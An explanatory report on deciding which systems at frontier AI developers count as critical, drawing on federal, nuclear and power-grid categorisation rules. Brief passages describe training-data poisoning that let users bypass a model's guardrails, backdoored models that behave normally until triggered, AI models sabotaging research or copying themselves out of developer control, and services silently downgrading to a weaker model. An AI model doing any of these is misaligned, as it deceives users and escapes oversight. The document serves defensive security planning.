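# Deciding which AI systems are critical from the harm their compromise could cause

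## What it means to call an AI system critical

In security work, a critical system is one whose compromise could cause harm above a stated level, and which therefore must have the strongest protection. The idea comes from safety engineering, where analysts ranked the parts of a machine by what would happen if they failed. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now face the same task. Their many systems include some that hold the model, some that test it, some that answer customers, and some that book meeting rooms. The strongest protection means isolated networks, vetted staff and slow procedures, and a developer that imposed all of it on every system would get very little research done. The developer therefore has to say which systems need that protection and why.

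*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the same constraint, that with finite resources "it is not possible to apply equal protection to all assets". Analysts first work down from the organisation's goals to the activities, systems and components that serve them. They then take a single component and trace upwards what its malfunction or compromise would do. The upward pass finds dependencies that the downward pass misses. At an AI developer, for example, anyone would think of the store that holds the model weights, the learned numbers that contain a model's capabilities, but the small service that issues login credentials for that store is easier to overlook.

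NIST's online glossary gives four definitions of *criticality*. One is based on the consequences of a system's incorrect behaviour, and another on how far an organisation depends on the system for its mission. These may amount to much the same thing for a government agency with a public mission, but they can differ widely for an AI company. Such a company depends heavily on its payroll software and hardly at all on an archived copy of last year's model, yet theft of the archived model could do far more harm to outsiders than a compromise of the payroll software. If the aim is to prevent harm, criticality has to be judged by the consequences.

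### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify compromises of a system by which of three properties is lost. The usual definitions come from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Confidentiality means that information is kept from people who should not have it, and its loss is unauthorised disclosure. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys information without authority. Availability means that people can access and use information when they need it, and its loss is a disruption of that access or use.

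For AI, the clearest loss of confidentiality is someone copying a model's weights without permission. They can then run the model without the developer's filters, and the owner may not notice because the original still works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risks of stolen weights as similar to those of weights that a developer publishes on purpose, but potentially without any of the mitigations. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, so estimates of the harm from such a theft are forecasts.

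Altered training data is the standard example of a loss of integrity. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should catch most sabotage. Subversion is harder to detect, because a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger) otherwise behaves normally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can verify a model's integrity by inspecting its weights.

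A service loses availability when it stops working, whether because attackers flood a data centre with traffic or because the power fails. Users usually notice at once. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that an overloaded AI service, instead of failing, may switch to a smaller model without telling users, so that an outage looks like a drop in quality.

Compromise is the common name for all of these losses, and for AI it needs to cover those caused by attack, by error and by the system's own actions. NIST defines the loss of confidentiality and of integrity by the word "unauthorized", which describes an attack better than it describes an engineer loading the wrong dataset by mistake, though both can do the same damage. Older software rarely caused such losses by its own actions, but AI models might. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,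 2026) sets out protections against the most capable attackers, and its threat model includes AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's control. It treats such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat.

*AI Security Map* (2025), which links losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability to harms for people and society, lists the most negative impacts under confidentiality. This counts the kinds of harm but does not measure their size. In the paper's table, the reconstruction of private training data leads to privacy and copyright problems, while contaminated training data leads to physical harm and to trouble in medical care and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the neglected property. Outages cost companies revenue, so they already have a market incentive to protect availability, and published work on weight theft has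 at least begun to address confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne are arguing for more work in their own field, but their point about incentives seems right, and it is a good reason to rate the three losses separately before combining them.

### Why the rating rests on impact

NIST defines risk as typically a function of impact, which is how bad the harm would be if a loss happened, and likelihood, which is how probable the loss is. A criticality rating normally uses impact alone, so it does not reflect the chance of an attack.

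When the draft of FIPS 199 came out, Ed Roback, then head of NIST's computer security division, said it was prudent to grade systems by potential harm because every federal system faces some level of threat and that threat changes every day, according to Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003). Under FIPS 199, agencies consider likelihood afterwards, when they combine the rating with information about threats and vulnerabilities to assess risk.

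One reason to rate how critical a system is by impact rather than by risk is that risk includes likelihood, which depends on the protection already in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of a model's weights would do $10 billion of harm and has a 10% chance of happening each year without special protection. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year. Strong protection cuts the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to $10 million. A billing system with a 50% chance each year of a failure that does $40 million of harm has an expected harm of $20 million, so it now ranks above the weights by risk. A manager who moved the protection to the billing system because of that ranking would remove the reason the weights ranked lower. A rating by impact avoids this problem because the theft would do $10 billion of harm however well the weights were protected.

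Frontier AI adds a practical problem because some of its risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant historical data from which to estimate a probability (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for considering likelihood as well as impact. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should sort AI systems by expected harm, with numbers for both severity and likelihood where possible, as nuclear and aviation engineers do. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. An impact rating cannot express that difference, so a system that any employee can reach gets the same rating as one in a locked room if the worst outcome is the same.

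A developer can use both positions, with impact deciding which systems are critical and likelihood deciding what to fix first. But impact ratings depend on probability more than their defenders suggest. FIPS 199 grades the harm that a loss "could be expected to" cause, so analysts must judge which harms to expect. Even the meeting-room calendar would be critical if they counted the possibility that a spy could use it to find an engineer and get a password from them. Ruling out that chain of events is a judgement about likelihood, and two honest analysts may rule out different chains.

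### Security, safety and whose harm counts

Security is defined by a cause, deliberate acts, and safety by a consequence, harm to people, so the two only partly overlap. Stealing a customer list is a security failure that probably injures no one. A faulty update that disables a hospital's software is a safety failure even though nobody intended it. A criticality rating covers both deliberate acts and accidents, and assesses them largely by the harm they could cause to people.

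Which AI systems count as critical depends on how harm is measured. Ziosi and colleagues compare two international standards and prefer the second for frontier AI. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. FIPS 199 falls between the two, because NIST counts harm to an organisation's operations, its assets and individuals, and tells agencies to consider the national interest.

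A company that counted only its own losses would protect whatever earns it money, even though the theft of a model would mostly harm other people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, raises this problem among other concerns. It calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Its participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important item. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the argument about losses to others does not depend on who makes it.

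### The systems to classify

A frontier developer's estate contains these main parts:

- The training cluster is the large group of linked computers on which the developer produces and modifies a model.
- The data pipeline collects, filters and prepares the material from which the model learns.
- The weight store holds the weights of finished models and the copies saved during training.
- Evaluation systems test what a model can do and how it behaves, and managers use the results to decide on release.
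- Safeguard systems monitor requests, answers and actions, and block those that the developer does not allow.
- Serving systems run the model for customers and for the developer's own staff.
- Outputs used by others are the text, code, decisions and actions that a model in service produces.

The training infrastructure consists of the cluster and the pipeline, along with the software and accounts that control them. Outputs belong on the list, even though they are products sent outside the organization, because others build on them and because they can reveal secrets. The *threat model* of Thiergart and colleagues counts outputs among the critical assets because a rival could use them to distil a model, which means training a new one to imitate its answers. The threat model also covers research and software that would help an adversary build something comparable.

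These parts are less separate than they look in a list. The training cluster writes the weights and the serving systems load them, so a thief could try to steal them from either of these as well as from the weight store. The same standard's *security architecture* therefore puts every system that needs direct access to the weights, including training and serving systems, inside specially isolated "Weight Enclaves".

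Ownership also complicates the question. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between those who use infrastructure, host it, set it up and build its components. A developer that rents its computers is only the user, and its most critical system may be in someone else's data center.

### Danger, use and compromise

People who call an AI system "critical" or "high-risk" may mean any of three things. They may mean that the model is dangerous because it could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into networks. They may mean that its use is sensitive. The EU's AI Act takes this approach when it places extra duties on companies that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. Or they may mean that the compromise of one particular system would do great harm, which is the subject of this report.

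Different ways of judging whether a system is critical can give very different answers. An evaluation system has no dangerous abilities and no customers, yet someone who falsified its results could get a dangerous model released. A model whose weights the developer has already published may be dangerous, but stealing those weights adds no further danger, while a tampered copy on the download page could hurt everyone who installs it. A modest model that helps a hospital sort emergency patients has a very sensitive use, though its weights might be worthless to a thief. The hospital needs the model to keep running and to remain unaltered.

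The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Ziosi and colleagues observe that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity means identifying threats to a system, whereas in frontier AI it sometimes means identifying threats the system poses to society. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two meanings with the labels "effect on model" and "effect on world". NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* makes a similar distinction, treating securing the components of AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work.

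The questions are distinct, but their answers affect each other. The harm a stolen copy could do depends on the model's capabilities, so a weight store may need a new rating when a more capable model arrives, even if no machine in it has changed. This is why developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger security. Errors in measuring a model's danger therefore also lead to errors in the rating. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that relied on these tests alone could rate its weight store too low.

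### Where the method runs into trouble

Calling a system critical requires a cutoff, which is hard to set because harm comes in degrees. FIPS 199 has three impact levels (low, moderate and high), and the highest covers both a major financial loss and the loss of life. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the capability thresholds above which a model needs the level of protection they describe, so two developers with similar models could reach different answers.

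Ratings that treat a system as either working or failed have no obvious place for partial failures. A service that has silently switched to a weaker model is still running, and so is a model with a backdoor. It is an open question whether extra grades would help operators or just cause more disagreement among them.

In many industries, operators respond to the compromise of a critical system by bringing it to a safe state, a condition chosen in advance in which it no longer threatens harm. But switching off an AI service does nothing about a copy of its weights that has already been taken, and if hospitals or power companies depend on the service, switching it off is itself a loss of availability.

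## Rules from government IT, nuclear plants and power grids

Since the early 2000s, regulators and standards bodies have graded other computer systems by the harm their compromise could cause. US federal agencies rate the information a system holds. Nuclear operators rate the functions a plant must perform, and owners of the North American power grid consider how much electrical equipment a computer could disturb and how quickly. The choice of what to rate matters because the same machine can count as critical under one method and fall outside the rules entirely under another.

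### Federal impact levels

A US agency begins by listing the types of information on a system, such as medical records, contract bids or sensor readings. For each type, analysts ask how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could be, and they pick a level from the definitions that NIST set in FIPS 199:

| Impact level | Adverse effect | The organisation's work | Assets and money | People |
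|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one primary function stops | Major damage or loss | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

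Any one entry in a row is enough to place a system at that impact level. A system whose failure could kill a patient is high-impact even if the agency would lose no money. Each agency applies the definitions to its own circumstances, so a loss that is major for a small agency might be minor for a large one.

Analysts write the three ratings together as a security category, SC:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

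Agencies may enter "not applicable" for the confidentiality of an information type, since some information, such as a public web page, is not secret, but they may not enter it for a whole system, because every system has some internal information that needs at least a little protection.

NIST works through the case of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds real-time sensor data, which the managers rate as not applicable for confidentiality and high for both integrity and availability. It also holds routine administrative information, which they rate low on all three. For each property the system takes the higher of the two ratings, which gives low, high and high. The managers then raise confidentiality from low to moderate, because an intruder who learned how the control system itself works could do more harm than the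 two types of data suggest. The final category is:

SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}

That last correction shows a weakness in the method. For simplicity, NIST assumes that the ratings of the information also cover the worst case for the programs that process it, so agencies need not rate the programs separately. The power plant's managers had to correct the result by hand, and an AI developer would probably have to do so more often. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests holds very little sensitive information, so an analyst who started from its data could easily rate it too low.

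### What the high-water mark discards

Under FIPS 199, an agency gives each system three ratings, one for each security property. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, reduces them to one overall level by taking the highest of the three, a rule called the high-water mark. A system is low-impact only if all three ratings are low, and a single high rating makes it high-impact. The overall level determines the baseline, the initial set of security controls that the agency then tailors to the system.

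Three properties, each with three possible levels, give 27 combinations. Under the high-water mark, one combination counts as low, seven as moderate and 19 as high. The rule therefore discards the most information about systems rated high. These counts don't mean that most government computers are high-impact, because real systems are not spread evenly over the combinations.

NIST rates a police system that holds only sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. That makes it a high-impact system with the same baseline as the power plant above. The single label doesn't show that the plant most needs correct and timely readings, while the police most need secrecy.

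NIST defends the rule by arguing that the three properties depend on one another, so compromising one ultimately affects the others in most cases. This is clearly true of credentials, because someone who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality and can then alter the system or shut it down. It is much less true of the content a system stores. Copying an archived model does not let a thief change the original, and a disk failure does not expose the data to anyone.

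NIST has partly conceded the point. Its later *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lets agencies weaken a control that protects only one property if that property's original rating was lower than the overall level. Agencies can do this only if they have kept the three separate ratings.

National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, follow different rules. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets these out in Instruction 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which builds on NIST's documents. In the previous edition, CNSS (2014) explicitly stated that it did not adopt the high-water mark. Analysts instead keep a separate level for each property and select controls for each, so a system whose data must stay secret but that can tolerate an outage gets strong encryption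 without costly spare capacity. This makes the process more complex, with 27 possible starting points instead of three.

Even with separate ratings, the federal scale has no level above "high". A hospital system whose failure could kill one patient gets the same level as a control system whose failure could kill thousands. NIST lets agencies add their own designators, and its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes an optional step in which an agency sorts systems of the same level into finer groups. In both cases, each agency decides what the extra divisions are. A frontier developer might rate its weight store, training cluster and safeguards all high, and the federal levels would then give it no reason to isolate one before another.

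### Nuclear plants grade functions first

In *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, published in its current form in 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises operators to list all the functions a plant has to perform, such as removing heat from the reactor or detecting an intruder, before they consider what equipment performs them. Operators grade each function by the potential consequences of its compromise. They then identify the computers that perform the function and give those computers the same grade.

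There are five security levels in the IAEA's example scheme, and level 1 is the strictest. (The SL1 to SL5 labels in AI security run the other way.) Computers with an important role in safety or security, which the IAEA calls sensitive digital assets, belong in levels 1 to 3. Levels 4 and 5 hold the rest of the plant's computers. The compromise of a sensitive digital asset can have consequences anywhere in a range of six steps, from best to worst:

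- no consequence
- negligible consequences
- limited consequences, such as a minor operating disturbance or poorer plant performance
- moderate consequences, such as a weaker ability to prevent, detect or respond to security events
- high consequences, such as the disclosure or loss of sensitive information
- severe consequences, such as sabotage with unacceptable radiological effects, or the theft of nuclear material

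The six steps do not match the five levels one to one. A leak of secrets ranks above a weakened ability to respond to an attack, probably because a leaked security plan helps someone prepare the theft or sabotage that rank highest.

Operators then grade each function on four factors. The main one is its intrinsic significance, meaning what would happen if nobody performed the function correctly. The second is how it could go wrong, and the IAEA ranks the case where the operator cannot tell that anything has changed as the worst. The other two are which functions depend on this one, and how promptly and accurately it has to work. The IAEA suggests that operators may need to assess a function once on its own and once with its dependencies, and keep the higher result. If a function's failure would lead directly to the most severe consequences, they give it the greatest significance and ignore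 the other factors.

This can give a different answer from ordinary safety engineering. For example, if a radiation detector used to protect workers fails, the consequences might be limited. But the same detector may also be used to catch someone carrying nuclear material out of the building, and a failure there could be far worse. The operator either grades the detector for the more serious role or buys a separate detector for each role.

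Grading systems by the functions they perform works well for many AI systems. An evaluation system, for example, can be graded on its role in deciding whether a model is safe to release, even if it holds little confidential data. An archived copy of a model is harder to grade because it performs no function. The IAEA covers similar cases by having operators also identify information as sensitive based on the harm its disclosure could cause, as with a site security plan. A developer that graded only functions would leave its archived weights unprotected.

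The nuclear method also uses a high-water mark. Operators group computers into zones, and every computer in a zone takes the level of the most important function performed there. The IAEA acknowledges that this can waste effort when a plant combines important and trivial functions in one system. Separating the functions also has a drawback, because more zones need more connections between them. The agency expects operators to revise their zones several times before they find a reasonable balance.

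### Inherent value and compromise value

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from systems and digital assets. Rowland, Sladek and colleagues, in *Application of a Simplified Process to Identify and Manage Sensitive Digital Assets*, summarise the tests in its Regulatory Guide 5.71. A system is critical if it meets any one of them:

- It performs a safety, security or emergency-preparedness function.
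- It affects critical systems, functions or pathways.
- It supports a critical system.

Operators must protect the "critical digital assets" on these systems from cyberattack. The NRC divides these assets into direct and indirect ones so that operators can apply lighter controls to some of them.

Rowland and colleagues, who come from two US national laboratories, Canada's nuclear regulator and a British consultancy, think this is the wrong place to start. A plant has a limited number of functions but an immense number of devices that could carry them out, and the devices differ from plant to plant. They propose a process of four steps:

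1. The operator states the security goals, such as keeping the chain reaction under control or preventing the theft of nuclear material.
2. Designers identify the functions that serve each goal and give each function and its computers a level, according to the harm if the function failed or went wrong. This level stands for the inherent value, and the designers ignore attackers at this stage.
3. Analysts take the most capable attacker in the official threat assessment, work out credible attacks, and assign a level from the consequences. This gives the compromise value.
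4. If the two levels differ, the stricter one becomes final.

One case concerns controlling neutrons in a reactor during normal operation in order to control reactivity, roughly the rate of the chain reaction. If this function failed, the plant would move from normal to abnormal operation, so the function belongs to category B, the second of three safety categories. On conservative assumptions, this implies security level 2. In the hypothetical plant, one controller, one network and several digital sensors and actuators perform this function, so they all start at level 2.

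The analysts then consider what an attacker could do. A large network offers more ways in, and it may contain off-the-shelf equipment with publicly known flaws. Once inside, the attacker might disable the more important category A systems, or degrade them so that they fail to detect dangerous conditions. The compromise value is therefore level 1, which is stricter than level 2, so every device on the network is assigned level 1.

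The third step exists because designers cannot foresee everything a compromised computer might do. Rowland and colleagues also worry that an owner may undervalue an asset and an attacker may discover its real worth. AI developers run the same risk when they rely on capability tests.

The third step has weaknesses, though. In the reactor case, the points about the network's size and off-the-shelf equipment concern likelihood, which a rating by impact is meant to leave out. The comparison in the fourth step can only raise a level, so any overcautious error is permanent. Rowland and colleagues say that the attacker analysis will never be as accurate as the functional analysis. They recommend keeping the two analyses independent, which would help, but an independent team will still tend to find attacks if it gets credit for finding them.

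### When "supports" takes in everything

The NRC's test for supporting systems has no obvious stopping point. If a system that supports a critical system is also critical, then so is anything that supports the supporting system. At a plant, the chain could run from a reactor's cooling controls to their power supply, to the laptop used to maintain the power supply, and to the server that updates the laptop. At an AI developer, it could run from the system that stores model weights to the service that issues credentials, to the computers of the people who run that service, and to the personnel database that records who still works there.

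Starting from functions does not by itself prevent this. Rowland and colleagues also consider a plant's physical protection system, which controls doors and detects intruders. They say most designs use a single undivided network, and they describe one zone with hundreds of devices. Controlling access to inner areas would put all of these devices at level 2. But an attacker could reach the intrusion detectors through a door controller, so the compromise value for the whole network is level 1, which requires the strictest protection. They concede that protecting every device this strictly may exceed the available resources and exhaust the security team.

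The result also differs from the approach in an earlier version of the paper, *Application of a Simplified Five Step Process to Identify and Classify Sensitive Digital Assets*, by Rowland, Sladek and colleagues. They explain there that draft IAEA guidance put physical security systems at level 2 because nobody can steal nuclear material by cyberattack alone, since someone has to go in and carry it out. That argument still holds for theft when a network is undivided. The devices moved up a level because an attacker could easily get from one to another.

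Their remedy is to divide the network by function and run the process again. They also limit how far a level spreads. Connected, trusted devices share a level, but two devices count as connected only if information has to pass between them regularly and no technical control restricts the flow. An operator can therefore either protect everything at the top level or pay for barriers that separate the devices. An AI developer has the same choice. Separation will often be cheaper, but it makes work harder for researchers who constantly move data and code.

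Other countries limited the chain more directly. According to Rowland and colleagues, British practice starts from the safety category and treats a category B system as category A if it runs the main control room displays, has a large network, or could cause a long shutdown if compromised. Canadian operators typically rate emergency-preparedness systems as low. Although such rules are crude, inspectors can check them.

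In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association of US nuclear operators, petitioned the NRC to narrow its cybersecurity rule to equipment whose compromise could lead to radiological sabotage. The industry's guide *NEI 13-10*, which the NRC has accepted, also turns the split between direct and indirect assets into a working test. An asset is indirect if the operator would detect and compensate for its compromise or failure before it could harm a safety or security function.

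This makes detection part of the classification. It reduces the burden while still recognizing that the supporting equipment can cause harm. It would help little with a model that has a backdoor, because the developer could not count on noticing the compromise in time, so the systems that could introduce a backdoor would stay in the direct group.

### The grid's 15-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. CIP-002 is the standard for deciding what to protect. Under the version that took effect in 2016, CIP-002-5.1a, a computer falls within the rules if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably.

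Owners may not exclude a computer on the grounds that a backup would take over. Redundancy protects well against random faults, but an attacker who can break into one computer can often break into its backup too.

The time limit keeps the rule from covering every computer that supports the grid, however indirectly. If the computer that orders a power station's coal fails, the turbines can run for days, and staff can order coal by telephone in the meantime. NERC wanted to cover computers that affect the grid in real time, and chose 15 minutes as a more precise definition of "real time".

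The 15 minutes are counted from when the computer fails to act as required or acts wrongly, not from the break-in. An attacker might plant malicious code in a substation's computer and wait a year to use it. The computer would still meet the test, because the damage would follow within minutes once the code ran. The IAEA lists delayed and conditional execution among the special features of cyberattacks, and counting from the break-in would leave out attacks that use them.

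The test misses harm that builds up slowly after the misuse begins. A planning tool that gave engineers slightly wrong figures for months might lead them to build or operate the grid badly, but it would probably fall outside the rules. FERC had doubts about this, and when it approved the current approach in Order No. 791 (2013), it directed NERC to survey which types of equipment, and how many, the 15-minute limit excluded.

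A 15-minute test would exclude serious cases if it were applied to AI. An outage at a service that helps to run a hospital could pass. Theft of model weights would normally fail, because the thief needs time to set up the model and use it to cause harm. Corrupted training data would also fail if the 15 minutes were counted from the training run. A longer limit would catch more cases, but no single limit seems right for both an outage and a theft.

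The nuclear industry's test for indirect assets handles this better because it compares how long the harm takes with how long the operator needs to notice and respond. Slow harm can still make a system critical if nobody would notice it, or if, as with stolen weights, noticing would not help much. The weakness is that operators have to estimate their own ability to detect an attack, and they have a reason to be optimistic.

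### Numerical lines and what owners do about them

Once a computer has passed the 15-minute test, its owner rates it as high, medium or low impact. NERC's criteria depend mostly on the size and role of the equipment that the computer serves. These are some of the main ones:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that coordinate reliability over a wide area, or that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid |
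| Medium | Computers shared by generating units with at least 1,500 megawatts at one plant; transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more; larger substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts |
| Low | Other computers within the scope of the standard |

Only control centres can be rated high-impact, so the computers inside a power station never are, however large the station. For substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts, owners add up points for each line. A line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points and a line of 300 to 499 kilovolts for 1,300. A substation is medium-impact if its total exceeds 3,000 and it connects to at least three other stations at 200 kilovolts or more. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines has 2,800 points, so it is low-impact unless another criterion applies. A fifth line brings the total to 3,500 and can make the substation medium-impact.

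The 3,000-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the physics of a grid doesn't change abruptly there. NERC adopted fixed criteria because its earlier approach had worked badly. Under the first versions of the standard, each owner devised its own method of finding critical assets. In April 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey of the results. Only 31% of the separate companies that responded had identified at least one critical asset, and 23% had identified a critical cyber asset. Among owners and operators of generation, 29% had identified a critical asset.

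Some of those companies were small and may have had nothing critical. But Assante thought that owners were leaving out critical assets, and they had an incentive to do so, because an owner that found none avoided most of the security requirements. This is the best evidence here against letting each organisation set its own cutoff. Thiergart and colleagues let organisations do this with their capability thresholds for AI.

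Fixed thresholds also give owners an incentive to stay just below them. Suppose a plant has four 500-megawatt units under one shared control system. The system could disturb 2,000 megawatts, which is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so it is medium-impact. If the owner splits it into two systems that control 1,000 megawatts each, both are low-impact. NERC allows this, and during the move to the current criteria it published guidance on how owners could divide their plants and show that the division was real.

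Whether this is gaming depends on how separate the two halves are. If they are separate, one break-in now threatens half as much power, and the rule has rewarded a real improvement. If both run the same software with the same flaw and rely on the same maintenance contractor, an attacker may still get all 2,000 megawatts. The rating does not reflect that shared risk because each system is rated alone.

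The same problem exists across sites, because many small plants and substations can each fall below every threshold while together controlling a great deal of power. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) considered coordinated attacks on many low-impact sites at once and recommended stronger protections for them, including authenticating remote users and detecting malicious traffic.

An AI developer that set a threshold based on model size or number of users could expect similar behaviour. Teams might split a service into several smaller ones that all load the same weights, and a compromise of those weights would affect them all. A developer using a numerical threshold would need to count together everything that shares a point of failure, which is harder than measuring megawatts.

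## Whether to recognise states between working and failed

A threshold in megawatts measures how much equipment depends on a computer, but analysts also have to decide which problems with the computer to rate. They can recognise only two states, working and failed, and ask whether the computer's function could be lost. Or they can also grade the conditions in between, such as a filter that catches most of what it should, or a gauge that shows normal pressure while the real pressure climbs. The choice affects which systems are rated critical, because a system can do its worst damage while everyone believes it is working.

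### Why undetected alteration ranks below open failure

The IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018), known as NSS 33-T, deals with the equipment that monitors and controls a nuclear plant. In paragraph 2.21 the agency ranks the effects that a compromise could have on the function of such equipment, from worst to best:

1. The function is indeterminate, because someone has altered the system's design or function and nobody has observed it.
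2. The function behaves in unexpected ways, but the operator can see this.
3. The function fails.
4. The function performs as expected, because the system tolerates the compromise.

Outright failure comes third, one step from the best outcome, because nuclear engineers plan for it. When a controller stops, an alarm sounds, a backup starts and someone goes to repair the controller. In *Nuclear Cyber Engineering*, Hewes (2026) of ANSTO, Australia's nuclear science organisation, places observable failure inside the safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe) and manipulation outside it.

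Visible misbehaviour ranks as worse than failure because a misbehaving system can still open a valve or send a false command, whereas a failed one has stopped acting. If nobody sees the misbehaviour, no alarm sounds, no backup starts, and staff keep making decisions from false readings. A hidden attacker also keeps every other option, including causing a visible failure when it would do the most harm.

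The order ranks kinds of effect in general, and particular cases can be exceptions. An undetected one-degree error in an office thermostat does no harm, while an obvious failure of emergency cooling might. The IAEA therefore has a separate severity scale, which runs from normal operation through expected disturbances to accidents more serious than those the plant's basic design covers. In *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, the IAEA tells operators to assess the consequences separately for each system and each type of effect.

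An AI developer has to rate the theft of model weights separately, because someone who copies them from a server leaves the server performing as expected, which is the best of the four outcomes. An unobserved change to a system's design is enough to make its function indeterminate, which is the worst outcome. A model with a backdoor is therefore in the worst state from the day someone plants the backdoor, even if every answer so far has been correct.

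### What the grid standard does with partial loss

NERC's 15-minute test covers computers that could harm grid equipment within that time if "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused". Partial loss therefore counts, but the result is only yes or no, whichever of the three conditions could cause the harm. The later rating of high, medium or low depends on the equipment the computer serves. Two computers serving the same substation get the same rating even if an attacker could only slow one down but could take full command of the other.

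That was the approved wording in April 2024, when NERC (2024) proposed to modify the definition. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 18 revised glossary terms, so the text in force may now differ.

NERC's term "unavailable" corresponds to failure on the IAEA's list, and "misused" covers both visible and hidden misbehaviour, but "degraded" has no exact match. A sensor that has become slow, or a filter that misses one item in twenty, has neither failed nor behaved as expected. It comes first or second on the IAEA's list depending on whether the operator can see the problem. NERC's definition doesn't distinguish between problems the operator can see and those they can't.

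A yes-or-no test can therefore be narrow or broad. A narrow test counts only the loss of a function, so it misses the two worst items on the IAEA's list. Only a broad test, like the one NERC uses, is a serious alternative to grades, because it counts any departure from normal that could do enough harm.

### The case for a yes-or-no test

A single line between working and failed is easier to inspect. In the early years of the grid standards, some owners could not work out whether their assets were critical, which FERC acknowledged in a January 2008 order, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011). The firm was writing about a proposal to replace each owner's risk assessment with 17 fixed criteria, which FERC approved in 2012.

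Fixed criteria can produce more than two categories, though. The next version of the standards, which FERC approved in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), introduced the three impact levels, and NERC still calls their criteria "bright-line". *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a law article, describes a wider move over twenty years from rigid lines to more flexible, risk-based frameworks. The grid's history is good evidence for fixed criteria but weak evidence for having only two categories.

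A yes-or-no test also leaves room for disagreement. Alrich (2015), who writes about the grid standards, objected when NERC treated the phrase "adversely impact" as needing no explanation. If a slow computer makes a control-room display lag by ten seconds, for example, reasonable engineers could disagree about whether that harms the grid.

Still, a scale of four states gives an owner three boundaries to dispute, rather than just the one between working and failed. An owner that wants lighter duties could describe a likely failure as reduced performance, or claim that its staff would notice an alteration. The grid owners in Assante's survey had a similar incentive.

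The last argument for a single line is that an attacker who can degrade a system can probably do worse, so grading the milder damage gives false comfort. Li, Rowland and Hewes, in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, provide a way to examine this. They divide attackers by what they know and estimate how often each group would cause each of the four effects on an unprotected system:

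| What the attacker understands | No effect | Failure | Visible misbehaviour | Undetected alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT | Often | Most often | Less often | Rarely |
| IT and industrial control equipment | Less often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| IT, control equipment and the plant's own process | Rarely | Often | Often | Most often |

An attacker can cut operators off from a controller by flooding the network, without knowing anything about the plant. Sending the controller a valid stop command requires knowledge of industrial protocols. Feeding the operators believable false readings requires knowing which readings they expect.

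On these estimates, the argument holds for the most skilled attackers but not for the least skilled, who can break things but can rarely alter them unnoticed. The estimates deserve only moderate weight because they are the judgement of three specialists, who support them with scenarios they devised themselves. Li and colleagues also note that ready-made attack software lowers the skill required. Their example is CRASHOVERRIDE, malware built to disrupt power grids, which attackers could adapt to other grids with little work. Adapting it to other industries would require knowledge of their physical processes, which its users had not shown.

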